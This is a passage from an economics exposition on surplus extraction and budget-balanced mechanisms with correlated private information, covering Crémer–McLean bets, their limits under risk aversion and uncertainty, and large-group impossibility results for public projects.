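The beliefs A, B, C and D are the corners of a parallelogram, so none is an average of the others. But A + C = B + D, so under any single fee schedule, the expected fees at A and C must add up to the same total as those at B and D. If the rents are 1 at A and C and 0 at B and D, a menu of schedules can recover them, but a single schedule cannot because the two totals differ.

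### Why the convex condition is sufficient

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019), in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, set out the standard proof, which constructs a separate contract for each signal.

Fix a signal k. Since p_k lies outside the convex hull of the other beliefs, the separating hyperplane theorem provides a flat surface that passes through p_k and has all the other beliefs strictly on one side. This surface corresponds to a side bet z_k, a list of amounts to pay or receive for each combination of the others' reports, with

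p_k·z_k = 0, and p_l·z_k > 0 for every other signal l.

The bet is therefore fair for an agent with signal k and unfavourable for everyone else. The contract for signal k charges the fixed amount R(k) plus the bet multiplied by a positive number a_k:

c_k = R(k) + a_k·z_k.

An agent with signal k expects to pay exactly R(k). An agent with signal l who chooses this contract expects to pay R(k) + a_k·(p_l·z_k). To make this more than R(l), the designer chooses

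a_k > (R(l) − R(k))/(p_l·z_k) for every other signal l.

There are finitely many such conditions and every denominator is positive, so a large enough a_k satisfies them all. Once the designer has chosen such an a_k for each signal, agents choose the contract meant for them and expect a payoff of zero.

When the condition fails, the designer cannot always recover all the rents. Suppose the other agent's signal is either high or low, and an agent with three possible signals believes that it is high with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Let the corresponding rents be 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The contract for the middle signal must charge an agent with the lowest signal at least 0 in expectation and an agent with the highest at least 0.8, or one of them could choose it and keep a gain. Because the middle belief is the average of the other two, an agent with the middle signal expects to pay the average of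 what the other two would expect to pay under this contract. That is at least 0.4, twice the rent that the designer is trying to recover.

Bets can also support decisions that fail the monotonicity condition. In the earlier quarry road example, the first best is to build when the neighbour's signal is at least as high as the owner's. Suppose the owner's signal is 0.4 or 0.6 and the neighbour's is 0.5 or 0.7. An owner with signal 0.4 assigns probability 0.2 to the neighbour having 0.7, while an owner with signal 0.6 assigns it probability 0.8. An owner with signal 0.6 who claimed 0.4 would also get the road when the neighbour has 0.5, which is worth 0.2·0.6 = 0.12 on average.

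To prevent this, the designer can require an owner who reports 0.4 to pay 0.2 if the neighbour reports 0.7, and give that owner 0.05 if the neighbour reports 0.5. This bet is fair for an owner whose signal really is 0.4, but an owner with signal 0.6 who reports 0.4 loses 0.15 on average, which is more than the gain from lying. Reporting truthfully is then optimal on average, though an owner with signal 0.6 who knew that the neighbour had 0.5 would still lie. Jehiel and Moldovanu's impossibility theorem does not rule out such bets, because it covers only independent signals.

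A statistician might instead elicit beliefs with a standard scoring rule, which pays people according to the accuracy of their forecasts. *Elicitability* (2025) explains why Cremer and McLean did not use one. Full extraction requires expected fees that match the rents exactly, but scoring rules such as the quadratic one give the designer very little control over what each agent expects to pay.

### What "generic" means, and continuous signals

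Economists often say that full extraction is "generically" possible, a claim about a fixed, finite number of signals. Lopomo and colleagues note that almost all beliefs satisfy the convex condition if the others' reports can form at least as many combinations as the agent has signals. Beliefs drawn at random from a continuous distribution would satisfy it with probability one. In the high/low example, only q = 0.5 fails the condition, and even q = 0.501 satisfies it. Yang and Yang call it well known that bets can generically achieve the first best for a public project under the interim standard.

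Whether full extraction is "generic" depends on the family of models considered. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, allow any finite number of signals and include every mixture of the models they consider. Full extraction is then the exception, because it fails in any mixture that includes a model where beliefs do not reveal values. Gizatulina and Hellwig reach the opposite conclusion for large sets of signals, using a different definition of "generic". Neither result shows how often real groups satisfy the condition for full extraction.

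McAfee and Reny extended the theory to continuous signals in 1992. They again require that an agent's beliefs after one signal never equal a mixture of the beliefs after other signals. They show that for any ε > 0, a finite menu of fee schedules leaves every agent with a gain between 0 and ε.

With a continuous signal, extraction is only approximate because nearby signals lead to almost the same beliefs. In the proof above, the expected cost of a bet to an agent with a nearby signal can be so close to zero that no finite a_k is large enough. Lopomo and colleagues give an example in which exact extraction fails even with an infinite menu. It fails because a belief can lie outside every mixture of the others even though no bet is both fair for that signal and strictly unfavourable for all the rest. This happens, for instance, where a curved part of the boundary of a convex set runs smoothly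 into a straight edge.

These results are uncomfortable for economists because they imply that a designer can almost entirely ignore the privacy of information. McAfee and Reny themselves wrote that the results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm". Heifetz and Neeman list the standard assumptions behind them: a common prior, a fixed finite number of signals, risk neutrality and no limit on what agents can lose. Most objections are to one of these assumptions, though another objection is that agents may collude.

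### Limited wealth

The fee must turn a difference in forecasts into a difference in expected payments. In the high/low example, the probability a high agent assigns to the other being high exceeds the probability a low agent assigns by 2q − 1, so the gap between z_H and z_L must be q/(2q − 1). This gap grows without limit as q approaches 0.5. The last column below gives the smallest z_H that works if the designer only needs to cover the expected cost of the first best, rather than collect the whole surplus.

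| q | Paid if the other is high | Received if the other is low | Smallest z_H that covers the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.51 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 1.35 |

At q = 0.51, a low agent could lose 13 on a project that is never worth more than 1.5 to anyone. Few people would agree to these terms, and some could not pay that much.

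The last column contains the best reply. A council that wants to build a flood wall only has to make up the shortfall of 0.14, not recover every rent. At q = 0.8, it can do this by charging each agent about 0.19 if the other is high and paying them about 0.05 if the other is low. A low agent still expects zero, and a high agent keeps a rent of 0.66, down from 0.8. The largest possible loss falls from 1.07 to 0.19, which many households could bear.

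This reply weakens as the signals approach independence. If no agent can lose more than 0.5, the first best is affordable in the example only when q is at least about 0.53. More generally, *Continuity in auction design* (Robert 1991), as summarised by Neeman, shows that when agents have limited liability or are risk-averse, the seller's profit and the total surplus change continuously with the distribution of signals. Agents keep rents when signals are independent, so they must also keep some when signals are nearly independent. The jump from "impossible" at q = 0.5 to "possible" at q = 0.501 therefore disappears.

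With more signals, the designer can also spread the penalty across several outcomes. *On the Optimal Use of Correlated Information in Contractual Design* describes a lottery, due to Riordan and Sappington, that rewards the agent after one outcome of a public signal and imposes the same penalty after every other outcome.

Full extraction generally requires the designer to be able to pay agents as well as charge them. Sato and Shirakawa (2025) point this out in *Allocating Common-Value Goods*, but they exclude payments to agents because they have in mind burdens such as waiting time. In the high/low example, if the designer cannot pay agents, a low agent who faces another low agent receives nothing to make up for a possible loss. The designer can then collect at most 0.70, the same limit as under ex post participation.

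### Risk aversion

In the high/low example, risk-averse agents still report truthfully, because doing so is best whatever the other agent's signal is. But a low agent gains nothing from the project and faces a pure gamble, so the designer has to offer better than fair odds for a risk-averse low agent to participate.

Suppose that agents have constant absolute risk aversion, which means that their attitude to a gamble does not depend on their wealth. We can measure this aversion by how much an agent would pay to avoid a coin toss to win or lose 0.5. At q = 0.8, a fee that depends on the other agent's report can cover the cost and be acceptable to low agents if they would pay no more than about 0.30 to avoid the toss, which allows for quite strong aversion. At q = 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.06. The first best is therefore possible with risk-averse agents, but the correlation has to be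 substantial.

*An optimal auction with correlated values and risk aversion* studies auctions in which each buyer has two possible values and constant absolute risk aversion. The seller's optimal auction leaves buyers no surplus if the correlation exceeds 1/3 in absolute value, no matter how risk-averse they are. (In the high/low example the correlation is 2q − 1, or 0.6 at q = 0.8.) The seller may still not collect all of the surplus, since part of the money may have to compensate buyers for risk. The paper also finds that a sufficiently risk-averse seller would not use full extraction at any positive correlation, even with risk-neutral buyers. A small council whose receipts depend on its residents' bets may be that risk-averse.

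### Exact knowledge of beliefs

Full extraction leaves no margin for error in the designer's estimate of q. Suppose the designer sets the fee for q = 0.8 and offers no rebate. If q is really 0.75, a low agent expects to lose about 0.07 and stays out, and if it is 0.85, a high agent expects to lose about 0.02 and does the same. The losses are much larger near independence. If the designer sets the fee for q = 0.51 but the signals are actually independent, a low agent expects to lose about 0.26.

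Gizatulina and Hellwig agree with Heifetz and Neeman that full extraction is unlikely in the real world, but attribute this to the designer's ignorance of how agents' beliefs depend on their signals. Yang and Yang also cite the fragility of full-extraction mechanisms when they turn to ex post constraints.

Again, the requirements are weaker for a designer who only wants to cover the cost. Suppose the council knows only that q lies between 0.7 and 0.9. It can charge each agent 0.30 if the other is high and pay 0.13 if the other is low. A low agent then expects at least zero throughout the range, up to rounding, and the extra revenue of 0.17 covers the largest shortfall, at q = 0.9. The council must still be sure that the signals are positively correlated. If q might be 0.5, a low agent might expect the other to be high half the time, and no fee that such an agent would accept could raise any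 money.

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, develop this idea in general. Their designer knows only that the beliefs at each signal lie in some set, and the contracts must work for every belief in it. They prove that full extraction is possible if each set of beliefs is disjoint from the convex hull of all the others. So if exact beliefs satisfy the original condition, full extraction is still possible after adding a small amount of uncertainty, but not a large amount. If the sets overlap enough, the designer can offer only a single contract, and under further assumptions the best such contract is a fixed charge. This could help explain why real institutions rarely ask people to bet on their neighbours' answers.

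Another robustness result, from Chen and Xiong, is that certain mechanisms designed to extract almost all of the surplus under one distribution also work for all distributions close to it. But Gizatulina and Hellwig observe that this approach relies on being able to exclude individuals, so it does not cover a public good that everyone can use.

Data can replace some of the missing knowledge. Fu and colleagues consider an auctioneer who has a finite list of candidate distributions, each satisfying the linear independence condition, and can observe samples from the true one. They let each bidder's fee depend on the samples as well as on the others' bids, so that a single auction extracts the full surplus under every candidate. The number of samples needed is one plus the difference between the number of candidates and the dimension of the space they span. If the candidates are linearly independent,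 one sample is enough. Using the samples to identify the distribution and then running the auction designed for it can require a great many samples, because some distributions are almost indistinguishable but need very different fees.

A council might get such samples from earlier surveys of similar towns, but it would have to assume that residents' signals there followed the same distribution. If the project has no close precedent, the council may have neither the samples nor the list of candidates.

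## Covering the cost exactly in every case

In the high/low example with q = 0.8, a fee of about 0.19 when the other agent is high and a payment of about 0.05 when the other is low raise just enough money on average, but the amount collected still differs from the cost in every case.

| Signals | Probability | Collected | Cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 0.4 | 1.37 | 1.40 | −0.03 |
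| Only one high | 0.2 | 1.64 | 1.40 | +0.24 |
| Both low | 0.4 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |

A bank or a state that finances many projects can absorb these differences. But Kosenok and Severinov (2008), in *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus*, point out that the designer may be absent when the mechanism operates, for instance if an earlier generation wrote it into a constitution. The budget must then balance exactly.

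If signals are independent, payments that cover the cost on average can be adjusted to cover it exactly in every case. Let R(s) be the cost minus the payments at signals s, so that R averages zero. Agent 1 also pays R(s) minus the average of R given agent 1's report, and agent 2 also pays that average. Together these extra payments equal R(s). Agent 1's extra payment averages zero whatever agent 1 reports, and agent 2's does not depend on agent 2's report, so neither has a new reason to lie. Börgers and Norman showed in 2009 that average and exact balance are equivalent under independent signals and interim participation, according to *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026). The argument fails when signals are correlated, because agents with different signals then expect different values of R from the same report.

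### Why two agents cannot bet with each other

Suppose the two agents in the high/low example must cover the cost of 1.4 exactly. We need only consider payments that treat them alike, because averaging any workable scheme with the same scheme with the agents' roles swapped gives a workable scheme that does so. Each agent then pays 0.7 when both are high and nothing when both are low. If only one is high, that agent pays some amount x and the low agent pays 1.4 − x.

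A low agent values the project at 0.5 when the other agent is high, so it takes part only if x is at least 0.9. A high agent expects 0.8·0.8 + 0.2·(1 − x) from reporting truthfully and 0.8·(0.1 + x) from claiming to be low. Reporting truthfully is best only if x is at most 0.76, so no x meets both conditions. For other values of q, the upper limit on x is 1 − 0.3q, which reaches 0.9 only if q ≤ 1/3. In exactly those cases, the agents' ordinary payments already cover the cost, so belief-based fees are useless.

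The reason is that agent 2 receives whatever agent 1 pays. If agent 1 pays the full-extraction fee, agent 2 gets 1.07 by reporting high and pays 0.27 by reporting low. Kosenok and Severinov call this an incentive to "rig the lottery".

A different bet would not help. Suppose payments between the two agents were fair to honest agents and made every liar lose on average. If agent 1 reported high or low by tossing a coin, all four combinations of reports would be equally likely, and agent 1 would have to lose on average. If agent 2 tossed the coin instead, the combinations would again be equally likely, and agent 2 would have to lose on average. Because the combinations are equally likely in both cases, each agent's average payment is the same in both, so both agents would have to lose. That is impossible, because whatever one agent pays, the other receives.

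### A third agent to hold the stake

The simplest remedy is a third resident who has no private information. This resident can pay the shortfall of 0.03 or 0.09 and keep the surplus of 0.24, breaking even on average. *Correlation, independence, and Bayesian incentives* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 2003) notes that one such person is always enough to balance the budget without changing anyone's incentives.

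A third resident with private information can also help. Suppose a neighbour gains nothing from the project but has a signal that matches each of the other two signals with probability 0.8. All three signals are high with probability 0.35, all three are low with probability 0.35, and each of the six mixed cases has probability 0.05.

Kosenok and Severinov give a payment scheme for signals of this kind. If one agent's report differs from the other two, that agent pays 2 units and the others receive 1 unit each. An honest agent pays with probability 0.1 and receives 1 unit with probability 0.2, breaking even on average. An agent who lies pays with probability 0.7 and receives 1 unit with probability 0.2, losing 1.2 units on average.

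The group can now set x = 0.9, at which a low agent breaks even and a high agent gains 0.14 by lying. With a unit of 0.15, a lie costs 0.18 on average, which is enough to deter it.

| Agent 1, agent 2, neighbour | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Neighbour pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, high | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.40 |
| High, high, low | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| High, low, high | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.15 | 1.40 |
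| High, low, low | 1.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 1.40 |
| Low, low, high | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Low, low, low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payments equal the cost in every case. High agents expect to gain 0.66, while low agents and the neighbour expect to break even. Agent 2 cannot make agent 1 the odd one out unless the neighbour also disagrees with agent 1.

The required payments again grow as the signals approach independence. At q = 0.51, an agent whose report differs from the other two would have to pay at least 2.65. Participation is still voluntary only at the interim stage, and even at q = 0.8, a low agent who faces two high reports loses 0.30.

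### When any gap can be closed

d’Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2004), in *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, identify the beliefs that allow a group to close any gap in its budget. Their condition C requires that for every function R(s) there are payments t_i with

t_1(s) + … + t_n(s) = R(s) for every s,

E[t_i(s_i, s_−i) | s_i] ≤ E[t_i(r_i, s_−i) | s_i] for every agent i, signal s_i and report r_i.

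The condition means that the group can raise or hand out any amount, even one that varies with the signals, without giving anyone a reason to lie. The 2003 paper explains it with two imaginary bureaus. A "preference bureau" finds payments that make truthful reporting optimal, ignoring the budget. It then tells a "beliefs bureau" how much money is missing at each profile, and the beliefs bureau collects that amount using only what agents believe about one another.

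For finitely many signals, d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that condition C holds if and only if every interim incentive compatible mechanism, including those with interdependent values, can be given new payments that balance exactly while keeping the same decisions and keeping truthful reporting optimal. If a higher signal never stops a yes-or-no project, the pivotal payments already make truthful reporting optimal under the first-best decision rule, so condition C is enough for exact balance. Condition C does not ensure that agents are willing to participate once they know their signals, although every agent can expect to gain before learning their signal.

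The first best for the quarry road fails that monotonicity condition, so it needs a stronger condition. Condition B requires that there be payments that always add up to zero and make telling the truth strictly better than any lie. If the designer multiplies these payments by a large enough number, they outweigh any gain from influencing the decision, so the group can carry out any decision rule, efficient or not. Condition B holds exactly when condition C holds and no agent has the same beliefs after two different signals.

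With two agents, condition B never holds and condition C holds only if signals are independent. With three or more agents who each have at least two signals, the 2003 paper shows that nearly all distributions satisfy both conditions. The proof uses bets between two agents that a third agent's report settles. Agent 1's report implies a forecast of agent 3's report, and agent 2 pays agent 1 according to the logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to agent 3's actual report. Agent 1 does best by reporting honestly, agent 2's report does not affect the bet, and agent 3 has no stake in it. The agents then exchange roles. Scoring rules of this kind were not precise enough for full extraction, but they suffice here because no agent's expected payment has to match a particular rent.

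Aoyagi (1998), in *Correlated types and Bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms with budget balance*, had already found a condition that is simpler to check. It requires a pair of agents i and j such that any two signals of agent i lead to different beliefs about the agents other than i and j. Agent j can then be the other party to agent i's incentive payments, because the designer can check agent i's report without using agent j's. Guaranteeing that every decision rule can be implemented also requires each agent to hold different beliefs after any two different signals. Aoyagi's result allows interdependent values and applies to almost every distribution.

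This condition is sufficient but not necessary. d’Aspremont and colleagues give an example with three agents, each of whom has signal 1, 2 or 3. Signals 1 and 3 lead to the same forecast of any single other agent, so the condition fails. But they lead to different forecasts of the other two agents as a pair, and payments that compare each report with both of the others satisfy condition B.

Even with three agents who must all take part, it can be impossible to achieve the first best with exact balance. The 2003 paper constructs an example in which each agent has four signals, 16 of the 64 possible combinations carry almost all the probability, and no exactly balanced mechanism achieves the first best. Such cases are rare in the space of distributions, and the paper presents its example as the first with more than two agents.

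### Adding voluntary participation

Kosenok and Severinov also require that no agent expect to lose after learning their own signal. They combine two conditions on beliefs. The convex condition of the previous section, which they call the Crémer–McLean condition, ensures that every lie changes the pattern of reports. Identifiability ensures that some agent can always receive the liar's fine without being tempted to lie.

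Let p be the true distribution of signals. It is identifiable if, for every other distribution q of reports, there is an agent i and a report r_i, with positive probability under q, such that

q(· | r_i) ≠ Σ c(s_i)·p(· | s_i) for all weights c(s_i) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over agent i's signals and the dot stands for the signals of everyone else. The right-hand side covers every pattern that agent i could produce by sometimes reporting r_i falsely while the others are honest. If the observed pattern is not among them, agent i's lies alone cannot explain it. The designer can therefore pay agent i when this pattern occurs without encouraging agent i to lie.

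Two agents fail this test, as the coin toss shows. When all four combinations of reports are equally likely, whatever one agent reports, the other reports high half the time. These odds are an equal mixture of the true beliefs (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), so either agent could have produced them. With the neighbour present, if agent 1 tosses a coin, its reports match the neighbour's half the time instead of 80 per cent of the time. No lie by agent 2 could have that effect, so agent 2 can safely receive part of the fine.

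When both conditions hold, any decision rule with nonnegative expected surplus is compatible with exact balance and interim participation, even if values are interdependent. The group can divide that surplus however it likes among agents and among each agent's signals. If either condition fails, the first best cannot be achieved for some value functions, though it may be for others.

With at least three agents, almost all distributions are identifiable, unless there are exactly three agents with two signals each, in which case 87.5 per cent are. With two agents, only independent distributions are identifiable, and these violate the Crémer–McLean condition.

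The result does not extend to ex post participation. Kosenok and Severinov show that this stronger guarantee rules out some efficient decisions even if the budget only has to balance on average. *Ex-Post Individually Rational, Budget-Balanced Mechanisms* (Severinov and Song, 2010) gives conditions for a decision rule to remain possible under this guarantee, and an algorithm for checking a particular rule.

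### A common shock to everyone's values

The bets above rely on a known distribution of signals. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) drops that assumption and studies private values that are all affected by a common shock. For example, a recession might lower what every resident would pay for a bridge, while individual tastes still vary independently around the new level.

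Hellwig concludes that exact balance and the first best are compatible if the designer knows the distribution and people can opt out only before they learn their values. With three or more agents and finitely many signals, condition C supports this conclusion. Hellwig leaves open whether exact balance is also compatible with interim participation in the model, where values fill an interval. With only two signals, the two can be compatible, because a common shock can produce the signals of agents 1 and 2 and the neighbour. This happens if the shock is equally likely to be high or low and each person's signal independently matches it with probability about 0.89.

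The answer changes if the same payments must make truthful reporting optimal, on average, for every distribution in this class. Hellwig proves that no mechanism for three or more agents can then achieve the first best, cover the cost exactly and treat agents alike. The class includes all cases in which values are independent draws from one distribution, and the proof uses only these cases.

Suppose a project costs 12 and each of three residents values it at 0, 2 or 11. It should go ahead if one resident values it at 11 and another values it at 2 or more. Consider what each resident should pay when the values are 11, 11 and 0.

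If almost everybody has value 11, a resident expects both others to report 11. The project then goes ahead whatever this resident reports, so the resident's payment cannot depend on their own report. When all three report 11, equal treatment and exact balance require each to pay 4. A resident who reports 0 while the others report 11 must therefore also pay 4.

If almost everybody has value 0, the most likely case is that both others report 0. The project then never goes ahead, and similar reasoning shows that nobody pays anything. Incentives therefore depend on the next most likely case. If a value of 2 is much rarer than a value of 11, this is the case where one of the others reports 11. A resident with value 2 will then pay at most 2, since reporting 0 would stop the project and cost them nothing. A resident with value 11 will also pay at most 2, since they could report 2 and get the same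 project.

At values 11, 11 and 0, the payments therefore add up to at most 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, 4 less than the cost. A designer who knew the distribution could avoid the conflict by choosing different payments for the two situations.

### Leaving the payment rule uncertain

Odahara's paper, published in August 2026, starts from a mechanism that makes truthful reporting optimal but sometimes collects too much. The designer announces several payment rules in advance, each of which balances the budget exactly. After agents have reported, the designer selects one of the rules by a fixed procedure that does not depend on the reports. Agents know which rules are possible but not how likely each one is.

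The method applies to the running example with w = 1.5. At signals (0.8, 0.6), the pivotal payments are 1.3 and 1.4, which together exceed the cost of 2.5 by 0.2. Under one rule, agent 2 can receive the whole excess, so the agents pay 1.3 and 1.2. Under another, agent 1 can receive it, so they pay 1.1 and 1.4. Both rules cover the cost exactly, yet each agent's highest possible payment is still the original pivotal payment.

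The method assumes that agents have max–min preferences, which means they judge each report by the worst payment rule that might follow. Agent 1 therefore acts as if the payment will be 1.3, and the original incentives remain. If agent 1 gave the other rule any positive probability, it would have a reason to exaggerate, because reporting 1 instead of 0.8 would raise the possible rebate from 0.2 to 0.3 without changing the pivotal payment or the decision. A max–min agent is indifferent between these two reports, so the method relies heavily on the max–min assumption.

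The method also requires that agents not know the probabilities of the rules. If they all knew the same probabilities, they would calculate their average payments, which would add up to the cost. These averages could not equal the original payments, because those add up to more. If agents know only a minimum probability for each rule, the method still works but requires larger payments. In Odahara's example, an auction collects 6 from a winner who values the object at 9. When each of three balanced rules has a probability of at least about 27 per cent, one of the rules charges the winner 14.

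Participation depends on the same information. If agents know only which rules are possible, suitable rules never charge anyone more than the original payment, so a mechanism that satisfied ex post participation still satisfies it under every rule. If every rule has a guaranteed minimum probability, agents still accept the mechanism when they evaluate it before the rule is selected. But in an auction of this kind that raises money, at least one rule leaves someone worse off than if they had not taken part.

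Odahara's main method can return an excess but cannot cover a deficit, so in the running example it helps only when w is above 1.

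## Beliefs that do not reveal values, and projects shared by many people

When two or three agents have correlated signals, bets on one another's reports can in theory pay for many worthwhile projects. Economists disagree about whether such bets still work for projects that may serve thousands of people, such as a sea wall or a sewer. The answer depends largely on how much people know about what their neighbours want.

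### Large groups with independent values

In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everybody's consent. They prove under very mild conditions that, if values are private and independent, the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero as the group grows. They are arguing against the Coase theorem, which holds that people who are free to bargain will always reach the efficient outcome. In one of their examples, the probability of a yes goes to zero even though everybody knows that a yes would be efficient.

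Rob had studied a related case a year earlier, which Kambhampati (2026) describes in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*. A profit-seeking firm wants to build a polluting plant and has to compensate the residents. Each resident privately knows the damage they would suffer and can veto the plant. Here too, the probability that the plant is built approaches zero as the town grows, under certain conditions on the cost per head and the distribution of damages.

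The reason is that one person's report rarely changes the decision. Suppose each of n residents independently values a project at 1 or 0 with equal probability. The project costs n/4, so on average it is worth twice its cost. With 20 residents the cost is 5, and the first best is to build if at least five of them value the project, which happens 99.4 per cent of the time. A resident with value 1 changes the decision only if exactly four of the other 19 value the project, which has probability 0.007. In every other case this resident could claim a value of 0 and get the same decision. Residents with value 0 will not pay on average, so a resident with value 1 will pay at most 0.007 on average. The whole group then pays at most about 0.07 on average towards an expected cost of almost 5.

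The designer can collect more by requiring more supporters, because a threshold close to the usual number of supporters makes each report more likely to decide whether the project is built. The last column of the table gives the probability of building under the second best.

| Residents | Cost | First best builds with probability | Second best builds with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
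| 20 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.016 |

A more general argument covers every possible rule. A yes-or-no decision has a variance of at most 1/4, and if values are independent, the parts of this variance due to individual residents add up to no more than the whole. In the example, changing a report from 0 to 1 therefore raises the probability of building by at most 1/√n on average across residents. On average, half the residents value the project, and each of them pays at most the increase in probability from their own report, so the designer collects no more than √n/2. Since building costs n/4, the probability of building is at most 2/√n, or 0.02 for 10,000 residents. Neeman reports that Mailath and Postlewaite's own proof gives a rate of n^(−1/4), and that Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky later established the rate of n^(−1/2).

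The project fails in large groups, even though the efficient decision is easiest to identify there. Hellwig points out that when many people have independent values, the average value is almost certainly close to its expectation, so a designer who decides without asking anybody loses very little. In the example, a council that can tax its residents could charge everyone 1/4 and build. The negative result therefore depends on each resident's right to refuse.

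This result also depends on the project's cost growing with the number of residents. If the total cost stays at 5, the second-best mechanism builds the project with probability 0.31 when there are 20 residents and 0.70 when there are 100. Receipts can grow with √n, where n is the number of residents. That is too slow to fund a sewer, which needs a pipe to every house, but fast enough for a lighthouse, whose cost doesn't depend on how many people use it.

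### When two people share a forecast but not a value

The remaining premise is that values are independent. If signals are correlated, the designer can usually recover rents through bets on other people's reports, even when each report has little influence on the decision. Correlation therefore seems to make projects shared by many people feasible.

Neeman argues that this rescue relies on a hidden assumption, that each agent's *beliefs determine preferences*. This means that any two signals that give an agent the same beliefs about everyone else's signals also give that agent the same value for the project. Someone who knew the agent's beliefs could then work out what the project was worth to that agent. Independent signals violate the assumption completely, since every signal then leads to the same beliefs. With correlated signals, a single pair of signals that lead to the same beliefs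 but different values is enough to violate it.

Neeman's example adds such a pair to a town with two residents. Suppose a bridge in the shipyard town costs 0.9. Commuters value it at 1. Newcomers value it at 0 and expect little demand from others. Onlookers are retired workers who value the bridge at 0 because they never cross the river, but they watch the morning traffic and so make the same forecast as commuters.

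| Resident | Value | Probability | Other is a newcomer | Other is an onlooker | Other is a commuter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0 | 4/14 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Onlooker | 0 | 5/14 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Commuter | 1 | 5/14 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

Under the first best, the council builds if either resident is a commuter, which has probability 4/7, so the expected cost is 0.51. A commuter who poses as an onlooker still gets the bridge if the other resident is a commuter, which has probability 2/5. The council cannot use a bet on the other resident's report to discourage this, because any such bet has the same expected value for onlookers and commuters. An onlooker will not pay anything on average, so a commuter must keep a gain of at least 2/5 and will pay at most 3/5. Together, the two residents pay at most 2 · 5/14 · 3/5 = 0.43, which is 0.09 less than the expected cost. In a town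 without onlookers, a fee that depends on the other resident's report would cover the shortfall.

Onlookers do little harm in a group of two if they are rare. If they are 1 per cent as common as commuters, the council can refuse to build whenever somebody reports being an onlooker. Commuters then gain nothing by posing as onlookers, and the council can use bets to recover the rents that remain. It gives up the project when the group has one onlooker and one commuter, but that happens less than 1 per cent of the time. Neeman likewise finds that the inefficiency in the example vanishes as onlookers become rare.

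The same policy would work very badly in a large group. If each of 100 residents independently has a 1 per cent chance of being an onlooker, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them is.

### Neeman's theorem for large groups

Neeman proves that, even with correlated signals, the probability of building the project goes to zero as the group grows under any mechanism that satisfies interim participation and covers the cost on average. The theorem assumes private values, risk-neutral agents with a common prior, and a cost of at least a fixed amount c per person. It also assumes that each agent has finitely many possible values, including zero, with an upper bound common to all agents.

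The crucial assumption is that, for some ε > 0 that does not depend on the size of the group, each agent holds each possible belief with probability at least ε and, given that belief, has each possible value with probability at least ε. So someone who knew everything an agent believed about the others would still be unsure what the project was worth to that agent, and this uncertainty would not vanish as the town grew.

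The proof extends the argument for independent values. If two signals lead an agent to the same belief, the others' signals are equally likely after either one, so they can't be used to tell which one the agent has. Neeman shows that the agents' values are therefore independent once everyone's beliefs are known, even if they were highly correlated beforehand. The designer can learn the beliefs at no cost by offering a menu of bets. But learning the values is then like the problem with independent values, where most reports have almost no influence and most agents can claim a value of zero, pay nothing and lose very little.

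The explicit bound in the proof falls very slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/12). With values of at most 1, a cost of 1/2 per head and ε = 1/2, it drops below 1 only when n exceeds 2^60, or about 10^18, so on its own it is uninformative for real towns.

For agents who value the project at either 0 or 1, however, applying the variance argument separately to each profile of beliefs gives a much tighter bound:

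probability of building ≤ (1/(2c))·√((1 − e)/(e·n)),

where e is a lower limit on the probability that an agent with any given belief has value 0. If e = 1/2 and c = 1/4, this is the earlier bound of 2/√n. If only one person in a hundred with a given forecast has value 0, the bound is about 0.2 for 10,000 people and 0.02 for a million. Neeman's conclusion is therefore relevant to large cities, if e really does stay the same as the group grows.

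### Informational size

In *Informational smallness and the scope for limiting information rents*, Gizatulina and Hellwig (2010) challenge this last condition. They study a public good with interim participation and show that, with many agents who are each "informationally small", a mechanism can come close to the efficient outcome and extract almost the full surplus. This holds even if nobody can infer an agent's value with certainty from the agent's beliefs. They argue that Neeman's opposite result rests on an implicit uniformity requirement, which is incompatible with agents being small because many others have information about them.

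McLean and Postlewaite developed the idea of informational size in their work on interdependent values. An agent is informationally small if their report, added to everyone else's, is unlikely to change the estimate of the underlying facts much. An agent's informational size is the smallest number ε such that a false report has at most probability ε of shifting the estimated probabilities by more than ε.

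Suppose the flood risk is high or low with equal probability, and each resident has a reading that is right with probability 0.8, with independent errors. With three residents, the other two readings disagree with probability 0.32, and the third resident's report then determines whether the estimated probability of high risk is 0.2 or 0.8. Each resident's informational size is 0.32. With 21 residents, the other 20 readings usually leave little doubt about the risk, and the size falls to about 0.014.

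When agents are small, a small reward can keep them honest. The council might pay residents whose reported reading matches that of a randomly chosen neighbour. An honest report matches with probability 0.68 and a false one with probability 0.32. Under McLean and Postlewaite's bound on the gain from lying, given earlier, the reward needed to guarantee honesty is about 68 per cent of the highest value anyone could place on the flood wall with 21 residents, and about 1.2 per cent with 41. It falls because the chance that one reading matters falls much faster than the number of affected neighbours rises.

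These rewards make it cheap to learn about a fact that everyone has evidence on, such as how high the river will rise. They do not by themselves solve Mailath and Postlewaite's problem, which is about what each person privately wants. Forty neighbours with good evidence about the river's height may not know how much a particular resident would enjoy a riverside park.

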